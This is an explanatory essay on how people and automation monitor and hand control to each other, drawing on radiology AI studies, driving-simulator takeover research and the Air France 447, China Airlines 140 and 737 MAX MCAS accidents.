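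Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this double-counting among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays using the image alone or adding an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve it.

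The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight overall, but also treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray. Their diagnoses got better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight.

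In theory, extra information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically how it can hurt someone who counts the same information twice. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. When the AI and the person draw on mostly different information, the advice helps. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a much better AI improves them. When the overlap is large, a person with AI advice is never the best choice, so either the person or the AI should decide alone.

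The model is simplified, but it fits the radiology results. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. A pilot and the automation cannot always divide decisions this way, because both have to deal with the same aircraft at the same moment.

### When one monitor influences the evidence about itself

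One party can also affect the signals that the other uses to judge it. A radiologist is supposed to check an AI system's suggestion against the image, but the suggestion can change how the radiologist reads the image. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

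For the inexperienced group, the error rate therefore rose from about 20% to about 80% in cases where the AI was wrong. This is compatible with giving AI too little weight overall, because a radiologist can undervalue its good advice and still follow much of its bad advice.

The machine can also affect its own measurements of the person. An alertness monitor that sounds a chime and waits for a button press measures a response it has just prompted. The pilot may be drowsy before the chime and again a minute later. Software that compares a pilot's actions with its own recommendations has a similar problem, because a pilot who follows every recommendation without thinking will match it perfectly. The software would record this agreement as competence, and the pilot might take the lack of warnings as a sign that the recommendations were sound.

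### Passive pilots and silent machines

Mutual monitoring can become circular without any major failure. In cruise, the autopilot holds the planned route whether the pilot is alert, bored or asleep. If the monitoring software uses the aircraft's path to assess the pilot, it mostly measures the autopilot's work and raises no alarm. A pilot who is awake but not paying much attention then assumes that the automation is working because there is no alarm, and checks nothing else.

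The Helios flight of 2005 shows that a correct flight path is weak evidence that the pilots are conscious. Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the automation kept the aircraft on its programmed flight plan until the fuel ran out over Greece. Shively and colleagues proposed that automation should act when a pilot leaves the flight plan without a plausible explanation. This trigger probably would not have activated for much of the Helios flight, because the aircraft stayed on its plan. The software would have needed to check the crew independently of the autopilot, for example by asking a question that only a conscious pilot could answer.

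Silence from a machine can be just as misleading. Airliners have a warning that sounds if the crew begins take-off with the flaps (wing panels that add lift at low speed) in the wrong position. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three accidents, in 1987, 1988 and 2008, in which the crew forgot to set the flaps, the checklist did not catch the omission, and the warning failed to sound. The warning was the last safeguard, and the crews had no sign that it was not working.

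If a working warning system catches 95% of flap-setting errors and never gives false alarms, it is 20 times more likely to be silent when the flaps are right than when they are wrong, so its silence is strong evidence that they are set. If the system has lost power, it is silent in both cases, and its silence is no evidence at all. Pilots cannot hear the difference between a working system that is silent and one that has lost power. A system that regularly passes a visible test gives them better evidence than one that only stays quiet, as long as the test covers the whole path from the sensor to the loudspeaker.

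Social loafing affects only the human in mutual monitoring, because software works the same way whether or not a pilot is watching. But the software's designers can produce much the same result. If they expect the pilot to catch most problems, they may set a high threshold for alarms to avoid false ones. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers relied on the operator in this way, while the operator relied on a car that usually drove well. This reliance had made both the engineers and the operator less careful, as in the last row of the table.

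### When each reports the other as faulty

When two monitors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which monitor is at fault. Suppose the software reports that the pilot is incapacitated, while the pilot reports that the software has failed. A healthy pilot would report the failure, but a confused pilot might also report one. A self-test by the software is not much more reliable if the fault also affects the test.

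Past error rates help in deciding whether to trust the pilot or the machine, but they favour different sides in different disputes. Most alarms about sudden incapacitation will be false, which favours the pilot. When a pilot and a reliable autopilot disagree about a target height, the pilot is usually at fault, which favours the machine. The decision should therefore depend on how often each is wrong about the particular matter in dispute, not on which is usually more reliable.

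A third source can settle some disagreements by majority vote. Suppose that three independent sensors answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability e. The majority is wrong when two or all three are wrong, which has the probability:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each of three sensors is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With two sensors, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, but they would disagree 18% of the time with no way to tell which was right. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for three components applies only when one working component is enough, such as when any of three monitors can raise the alarm. That arrangement misses only 0.1% of problems, but if each monitor also gave a false alarm on 10% of checks, at least one would do so on 27% of them. Majority voting reduces false alarms to 2.8% but raises misses to 2.8%.

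Voting also depends on errors being independent. If a shared fault misleads all three sensors 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 7.7% of the time, mostly because of the shared fault. In US Central Command's account of the Navy F/A-18 shootdown, three Patriot units made the same mistake and took their agreement as confirmation.

The second pilot could cast the deciding vote when a colleague and the automation disagree, provided they have separate evidence, such as a standby instrument or the view outside. If both pilots rely on the same faulty display, they count as only one vote. Voting also works better for measurements, such as height, than for judgements of a pilot's fitness or intentions. Three sensors may confirm that the aircraft has turned off its route without showing whether the pilot is confused or avoiding a storm.

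When no third source exists, the safest response is often one that works whichever monitor is right. In cruise, the autopilot can hold height and course while someone wakes the other pilot or calls a controller. Near the ground there may be no time for this, so designers have to decide beforehand which monitor's command prevails.

### Why cross-checking between pilots still works

Despite the laboratory results, airlines still have reason to make pilots check each other. A second pilot can take over from an incapacitated colleague, as the American accident data from the 1980s show. The second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a wrongly set height, but these catches are recorded much less often. ALPA, the American pilots' union, points out that nobody keeps statistics on the accidents that pilots prevent.

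Accident reports are one-sided for the same reason. A NASA presentation on flight-path monitoring cites a 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board that found inadequate monitoring in 31 of 37 accidents, and a 1998 study that found it in 63%. Those figures don't measure how often monitoring succeeds. If crews made 1,000 dangerous errors and caught 999, the accident caused by the other one would still count as a failure of monitoring.

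Observations of ordinary flights are more useful. Berman and Dismukes watched 60 flights at three airlines and, according to NASA, found that crews departed from checklist and monitoring procedures between one and 19 times per flight. So although cross-checking is valuable, crews fall well short of the standard airlines set for it.

Pilots also work under better conditions than the Berlin participants did. They sit side by side and announce changes aloud, and the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring make clear who should watch the flight path. The Berlin partners had identical duties, could not communicate and, in the worst-performing groups, knew that nobody would examine their individual work. A monitoring pilot who misses a deviation may have to explain it to the captain or an instructor.

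### Conditions that preserve the benefit

Cymek's results suggest that monitors should know that someone will assess their individual performance as well as the crew's. Airlines could assess individuals in simulator training, where instructors can make the automation fail and see which pilot notices. Recording every pilot's checks on ordinary flights would provide more data, but pilots who fear for their licences may then concentrate on making their recorded checks look good.

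The monitors also need different evidence. Alex Moehring, a researcher on the radiology study, argues that a slightly less accurate AI may help a team more if it uses information the person has not seen, as reported in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In an aircraft, this favours a monitor with its own sensors over a more sophisticated one that shares the autopilot's. The display should show where each reading comes from, or the pilot may treat two readings from the same sensor as independent evidence.

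When there is time, as there is not in a stall, people should form their own view before they see the machine's. For instance, a pilot can work out a rough fuel figure before reading the computer's, so that the computer doesn't influence the estimate. The pilot still has to decide what to do if the two figures differ.

In the same Wharton discussion, Gérard Cachon says as AI improves, employers have to pay more to motivate careful inspection. He suggests making inspection quicker and easier. For a pilot, that could mean showing the automation's target next to the reading it should match, so that a check takes one glance.

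Finally, manufacturers have to test the person and the machine together, after the two have worked together long enough to adapt to each other. Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests would give the 1% in the table, even if the pair missed 15% in service.

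## Handing control back to a person

In most designs for joint control, the person takes over as a last resort when the machine can no longer handle the situation. Control can be handed over in either direction, but a handover from machine to person is usually more dangerous because machines tend to disengage when conditions are already difficult.

In the formula p(1 − c) + q, the chance c that a person catches the machine's failure then depends on time. Suppose that a person needs T seconds to take over safely and has B seconds before an accident becomes unavoidable. Then:

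c = P(T ≤ B)

The time a person needs to take back control varies widely between people and occasions, so the average is a poor basis for a design. If engineers allow only the median time, half of all takeovers will come too late.

### The stages of a handover

Most measurements of these stages come from driving simulators, where experimenters can switch off the automation without hurting anyone.

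| Stage | What has to happen | Time in driving experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The machine signals that the person must take over | Depends on how early the machine detects its own limits |
| Attention | The person looks up at the road | Often about a second |
| Understanding | The person works out where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving | 7 to 12 seconds for positions, 20 or more for speeds |
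| Decision | The person chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Rarely measured separately |
| Physical control | The person starts to brake or steer | About 3 seconds on average |
| Stable control | The person steers steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds |

The figures for understanding come from Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), who showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Placement stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 takeover studies to get the average time to take physical control, and Merat and colleagues (2014) measured how long steering took to settle.

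These experiments used different tasks, so their times should not be added together, but they suggest that drivers start to steer or brake several seconds before they could know where all the nearby cars are. A sensor that checks for hands on the wheel will report a successful takeover while the driver is still unfit to change lanes. Similarly, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that drivers doing distracting tasks regained control almost as quickly as other drivers but drove worse afterwards.

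### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. Its flight-control computers normally use the middle reading and reject any that differs too much from the other two. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The computers could not identify the right speed by comparing the readings because the ice had affected several probes at once.

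The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which left the engine power where it was. The flight controls also changed from normal law to alternate law, which are different sets of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law includes envelope protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The version of alternate law that applied here did not. Fore-and-aft stick movements worked much as before, but sideways movements now acted directly on the surfaces that roll the aircraft, so the pilots had to take over an aircraft that handled differently from the one they were used to.

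The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about ten minutes earlier. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the pilot monitoring had 6,547. Neither had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

| Seconds after autopilot disconnection | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts to roll right | Pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly | Pilot monitoring asks what it is |
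| 11 | Nose is rising | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | Speed on the left display is correct again; height is about 37,000 feet | Pilot monitoring has asked for a descent; pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough |
| 46 | Stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds | Pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Captain returns |
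| 263 | Recording ends | |

The pilot flying had physical control almost at once, but the crew never understood what was happening. The original fault was brief, with the left display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. The pilot monitoring prolonged the fault on the right by switching that display to another source just before the original one recovered.

The computers had detected the sudden drop in measured speed, but the warning display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and some protections. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead crews to worry about flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

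Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise produced no warning messages, and the real failure produced many. Both called out the loss of speed, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. It would have included switching off the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's stick movements.

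### Why the stall warning did not help

In cruise, the wing's angle to the oncoming air is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the A330's stall warning. Turbulence can therefore set off the warning briefly when the aircraft is in no danger of stalling. In earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings, most crews who heard the warning considered it irrelevant. The A330 did not show pilots the wing's angle to the air, and without valid airspeed readings the display could not mark the stall speed either.

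The flight director may have made things worse. Its bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and shortly before the long stall warning they came back in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalling wing for a sign of excessive speed, since he twice reduced thrust and said he had the impression of speed.

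To prevent false alarms, the computers treat the angle sensors as unreliable when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the stall warning stopped, although the angle was over 40 degrees. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

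This reversal cannot explain why the crew entered the stall, because by then the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds and neither pilot had mentioned it. The BEA also thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

### The sidesticks

The A330's two sidesticks are not mechanically linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other stick does not move. Each stick is also on its pilot's outer side, where the other pilot cannot easily see it, especially at night. The pilot monitoring saw the climb on the instruments and told his colleague several times to descend, but he could not feel his colleague pulling.

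About 92 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and gave his own stick priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately without saying so. Later, both pilots moved their sticks at the same time.

The BEA noted how hard it was for the pilots to see each other's inputs on the unlinked sticks, but did not list this among the causes and contributing factors of the crash. Popular accounts often treat the unlinked sticks as a main cause. Linked controls would have given the pilot monitoring another clue, but they do not guarantee recovery. In February 2009, near Buffalo, New York, the captain of a turboprop airliner pulled back during a stall on a column linked to the first officer's, and the aircraft crashed.

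### The investigators' explanation and the court's

The recorders show what the pilots did with the sticks but not why, and the pilots can no longer be asked. The BEA could easily explain the first pull by startle and by a false loss of about 300 feet on the altimeter, which the pilot may have wanted to correct. It was less sure why he kept pulling. Its suggestions include his earlier wish to climb out of the clouds, a preoccupation with the rolling motion, and mental overload. Sébastien David, who led the human-factors group, suggested that the pilots may have been too absorbed in what they saw to register the alarm, according to AIN's *Court Acquits Airbus, Air France in AF447 Manslaughter Trial* (2023).

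The criminal case took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

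In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court blamed Airbus for not displaying a message that explained the origin of the failure, not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underestimating the failure's seriousness and informing airlines too slowly. It blamed Air France for inadequate training and for doing too little about similar incidents its crews had experienced in 2008 and 2009. The court concluded that these faults had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths.

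The court and the BEA agree that the display did not identify the fault, but they give the pilots' actions different weight. The BEA listed inappropriate control inputs and a failure to diagnose the stall, along with problems in training and design. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" but did not rule out pilot errors. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents, while the court had to decide whether the companies were guilty.

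The court reasoned that a message in the first seconds would have let the crew react properly. That is plausible but not certain, because both co-pilots noticed the speed problem within about ten seconds and still did not turn to the procedure. There is also some tension over when the aircraft was lost, since the court cites experts who considered it recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain came back.

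Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicted the decisions of 2019 and 2023.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense and the heart speeds up. People feel surprise when events do not fit their understanding of the situation, and it can last until they form a better one. The disconnection alarm could produce both, because it interrupted a quiet cruise and did not indicate why the autopilot had disconnected.

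The BEA considered surprise in the first three seconds natural for any crew. The more serious problem was that the pilots' failure to understand the situation and the breakdown in their teamwork then made each other worse. Simulator training prepares pilots poorly for this, because they usually know roughly which failure is coming. In an experiment with 20 airline pilots, Landman and colleagues (2017) found that pilots followed the steps of a stall recovery less well when the stall surprised them.

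### Experiments on being out of the loop

People can also be slow to take over even when they aren't startled. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by engineers. When the system failed, they had to choose for themselves. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide, and awareness was lowest under full automation. People still noticed the information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had passively received answers instead of working them out.

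This suggests keeping people involved in decisions, but a later experiment complicates that advice. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task with several degrees of automation. Automating the selection of an option lowered workload and improved awareness. People recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions, although that kind of automation helped most in normal operation. Wickens and colleagues pooled a set of studies and found the greatest harm when automation extended to choosing the action. The three results do not establish a rule about which part of a task people should keep, and the tasks were much simpler than flying.

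Flight 447's captain was outside the cockpit when the emergency began. He returned about a minute and a half later to find the aircraft falling and two colleagues who could not tell him why. He had the most experience of the three but had missed the events that would have made the instruments easier to interpret. A pilot woken from rest has the same difficulty, even when the aircraft has not stalled.

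### Which flying skills fade

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without practice. The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills well, but their mental skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. On arrival at an airport, pilots using the autopilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions. With the autopilot off, they did so on 11 of 48 with a flight director and 7 of 48 without one. The differences were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 pilots could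 easily miss a real one. Breaking off an approach by hand was harder, and pilots missed the assigned speed on 14 of 64 occasions.

Casner and colleagues tested pilots' mental skills by having them navigate without the flight management computer and diagnose instrument failures without the usual warnings. In one of these failures, all the airspeed displays showed the same wrong value. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with these tasks than with hand-flying. When they navigated without the computer, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 32 occasions, and those misses averaged 4,686 feet. Errors that large suggest that the pilots had lost track of the plan rather than handled the aircraft poorly.

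The pilots' thoughts also wandered more when the automation did more. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they hand-flew with a flight director and 7% when they hand-flew without one. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more did worse on the mental tasks but not on hand-flying. This fits the idea that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, but does not prove it, because less capable pilots might also be more easily bored.

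The newer evidence is mostly indirect. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 loss-of-control accidents and incidents in airline safety reports from 2010 to 2024. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's condition or wrong control inputs. Because the count combines these categories, it cannot show how often faded hand-flying skill was to blame. Even a pilot in constant practice can recognise a stall too late. Leonidov also models skill as decaying exponentially without practice and bases the rate partly on results from Casner and colleagues. But their study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how fast a skill fades.

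### Cars that ask the driver to take over

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away from the road but may signal them to resume driving. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse, so a short takeover time can be a sign of haste.

People take much longer when the handover is less urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take control at their own pace on a simulated motorway. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency, so these times are not minimums.

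United Nations rules for Level 3 motorway systems give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, except in a severe failure. The simulator results suggest that this is enough time for most drivers to take the wheel and see roughly where other cars are, but do not show that it is enough to regain steady control or judge the speed of traffic in the next lane. A few drivers will need longer or will not respond at all, so the car needs its own fallback.

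At 130 kilometres an hour a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so it would have to detect a stationary obstacle from at least that far away to give the driver the full ten-second warning. At 60 kilometres an hour, 170 metres is enough.

The first Level 3 cars worked mainly in slow motorway traffic. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. The market then shrank. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025, and in January 2026 Mercedes left the feature out of its revised S-Class for the time being and concentrated on a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. In December 2025, however, China approved two Level 3 models for limited stretches of road. Carmakers reportedly pulled back in Europe because of high costs and weak demand, so their retreat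 is not evidence that drivers had failed to take over.

### What could make handovers safer

An earlier warning works well for limits that the machine can predict. A car can warn its driver minutes before the mapped motorway ends. Flight 447's computers could have given a clearer warning but not an earlier one, because the speed readings collapsed within seconds. Trying to predict such failures would also cause more false alarms.

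In a gradual transfer, the machine keeps some control while the person's steering settles. This could help during the 35 to 40 seconds in which drivers are still unsteady, but only if the machine can still control the vehicle competently. An autopilot without a valid airspeed, for example, may be unable to help. Gradual transfer also makes it harder for drivers to learn how the vehicle responds to their own movements.

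Spoken confirmation tells both people who is in control. Flight 447's crew did this correctly at the start, when the pilot flying announced that he had the controls and his colleague acknowledged it, but they had no agreed plan. If the pilot flying had also said what height and nose angle he was aiming for, his colleague could have challenged the climb sooner. Spoken confirmation would have helped more later, when the two pilots took control from each other within seconds.

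Regular manual flying is worthwhile, but some kinds of practice help more than others. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two ever practised without either, and none practised navigating without the computer. Following the flight director's bars exercises the hand-eye skills that fade least. Pilots would gain more from working out the route, speed and thrust themselves, and from handling unexpected failures in a simulator. They have little chance to practise at high altitude on ordinary flights, because airliners there normally need the autopilot to hold their height precisely.

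The most reliable remedy is a machine that can keep the vehicle safe if nobody takes over. A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour and braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared stops in about 160 metres, less than half the distance it would cover during a 10-second warning. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the car should pull over if it can. The driver's response then matters less, because a missed request leads to an inconvenient stop instead of a collision.

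An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its automation could keep flying with less information. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the procedure is to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which a computer can do without Pitot probes. Newer Airbus aircraft can also calculate a backup speed from the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On flight 447, such automation would have had to fly without reliable airspeed readings for about a minute.

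## When pilot and automation act against each other

A handover should leave one party flying the aircraft, but sometimes the automation keeps moving the controls while the pilot moves them towards a different goal. On flight 1951, the autothrottle closed the throttles that the first officer had just opened. Pilots and automation moving the nose in opposite directions led to the crashes of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 610 people in total.

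### Elevators and trim

Pilots raise and lower an airliner's nose by changing the forces on its tail. The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the back, and the elevators are flaps hinged to its rear edge. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, and the nose responds quickly. Continuing to pull or push is tiring, so for a lasting change the pilot trims the aircraft, using a motor that slowly tilts the whole stabiliser until the nose stays where the pilot wants it with no force on the column. Autopilots trim in the same way.

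The stabiliser is slower than the elevators but more powerful. If a pilot uses the elevators to lower the nose while the automation uses the stabiliser to raise it, the pilot may get the better of it at first and lose later. Let S be the stabiliser's nose-up effect and E the elevators' nose-down effect, in the same units. The net nose-up effect is:

N = S − E

Suppose the pilot wants N to be −2 and keeps adjusting E to hold it there. The autopilot is set to climb, and because the aircraft isn't climbing, it adds 1 unit to S every second. After five seconds S is 5, E is 7 and N is still −2, so the flight path looks right and only the growing force on the column suggests a problem. If the elevators can supply at most 10 units, they reach their limit after eight seconds. From then on the nose-up effect grows however hard the pilot pushes.

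The pilot and the autopilot each correct for what the other does. The autopilot trims further because the pilot is pushing, and the pilot pushes harder because of the extra trim. Switching off the autopilot after eight seconds stops S at 8 but does not return it to 0, so a pilot who then stops pushing is left with a net nose-up effect of 8.

The pilot and the automation can also work against each other on a single control. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of the Nagoya crash and related accidents, describes an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in 1993. The automation had started to abandon the landing, and the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand. One lever slipped free and went to full thrust, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. That pilot could at least feel which lever the automation was moving. When the pilot and the automation move different control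 surfaces, the pilot can feel that the column is heavy but not why.

### China Airlines flight 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600R was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand in good weather. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. The go lever sits below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move it in the same direction as they move the thrust lever to reduce thrust. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) that this layout made such a slip possible.

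Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its normal path. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not determine which pilot, but thought the crew probably wanted help returning to the normal path. Because the go-around mode was still active, the autopilots began to fly a go-around. The first officer, on the captain's orders, kept pushing the nose down.

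In about 18 seconds the autopilots moved the stabiliser nose-up from 5.3 degrees to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. The first officer pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, apparently to relieve the force, but that switch has no effect while an autopilot is on. For a while his push cancelled the trim, and the aircraft began to descend when he reduced thrust, so the crew could believe that the approach was recovering. But the A300's stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so his push could not offset the trim for long.

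After 31 seconds of this conflict, the first officer switched the autopilots off. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." Eight seconds after he disconnected the autopilots, an automatic protection against stalling sharply increased the thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and asked, "What's the matter with this?" He then decided to go around after all and added power. The nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the go lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

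The captain had twice pointed out during the conflict that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew seem to have tried to leave that mode by pressing the button for landing mode. This was a natural thing to try, but it did not work because a pilot had to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode. The captain may also have thought that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, perhaps because of his experience on the Boeing 747.

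### The warnings before Nagoya

Pushing or pulling the column with a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode or the last part of an automatic landing. In those cases, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. Airbus intended this override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. Its manual warned them not to override an autopilot that was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling whether it was.

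Three crews had already had the same problem and recovered. In 1985 an A300 crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot was trying to hold a selected height. At Helsinki in 1989 a captain triggered the go levers by accident, and the nose rose to more than 35 degrees. At Moscow in 1991 an A310 crew pushed against the autopilot during an intended go-around. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft repeatedly climbed, stalled and dived before the crew regained control.

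After the first incident, Airbus introduced the 15-kilogram disconnection, but not for go-around mode. In June 1993 it offered airlines a modification that extended the rule to go-arounds above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", not "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None went for repair in the ten months before the crash. The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the extreme trim. After the crash, China Airlines modified its fleet in just over four months.

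Airbus had also removed a warning that might have helped. During development, the A300-600 made a distinctive sound whenever the stabiliser kept moving, in manual or automatic flight. British regulators asked for less of this noise in the final moments of automatic landings, but Airbus removed it for all flight with the autopilot in command. The only remaining signs of this movement were an indicator and two turning wheels on the central console, which were hard to see in a dark cockpit and outside the view of a pilot looking at the runway.

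Training had not filled the gap. The first officer's 1992 simulator record has a tick beside an exercise on autopilot misuse during a go-around, but the commission could not establish what he had practised. The checklist for the captain's course that year did not include the exercise.

### Mode confusion and automation surprises

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots used automation in the 1990s, explained why such errors became harder to avoid as cockpits grew more automated. A simple machine changes mode only when its user changes it. An airliner's automation also changes modes by itself, for example on reaching a chosen height, so pilots have to keep track of changes they did not make. Sarter and Woods called their 1995 paper on the subject *How in the World Did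 We Ever Get into That Mode?*

They called it an "automation surprise" when automation does something its users did not expect. They argued that such surprises are most likely when a system can act without an immediate command and gives little feedback about what it is doing. The A300 in go-around mode fits that description because it moved its most powerful pitch control silently.

"Mode confusion" describes flight 140 only loosely. The captain read the mode label correctly and repeated it aloud, but he did not know what the mode did to the stabiliser when a pilot pushed against it, so a larger or brighter label might not have saved the flight. The label could also mislead, because selecting only a new vertical mode removed "GO AROUND" from the display while part of the go-around function remained active.

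### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, these engines tend to lift the nose, so the pilot needs less force to raise it further. Certification rules require the pilot to feel increasing resistance as the aircraft approaches a stall. To restore that resistance, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

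The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, which is the wing's angle to the oncoming air. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that MCAS used only the sensor on the same side as the flight computer in charge. The left computer took charge when the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. The same bad sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

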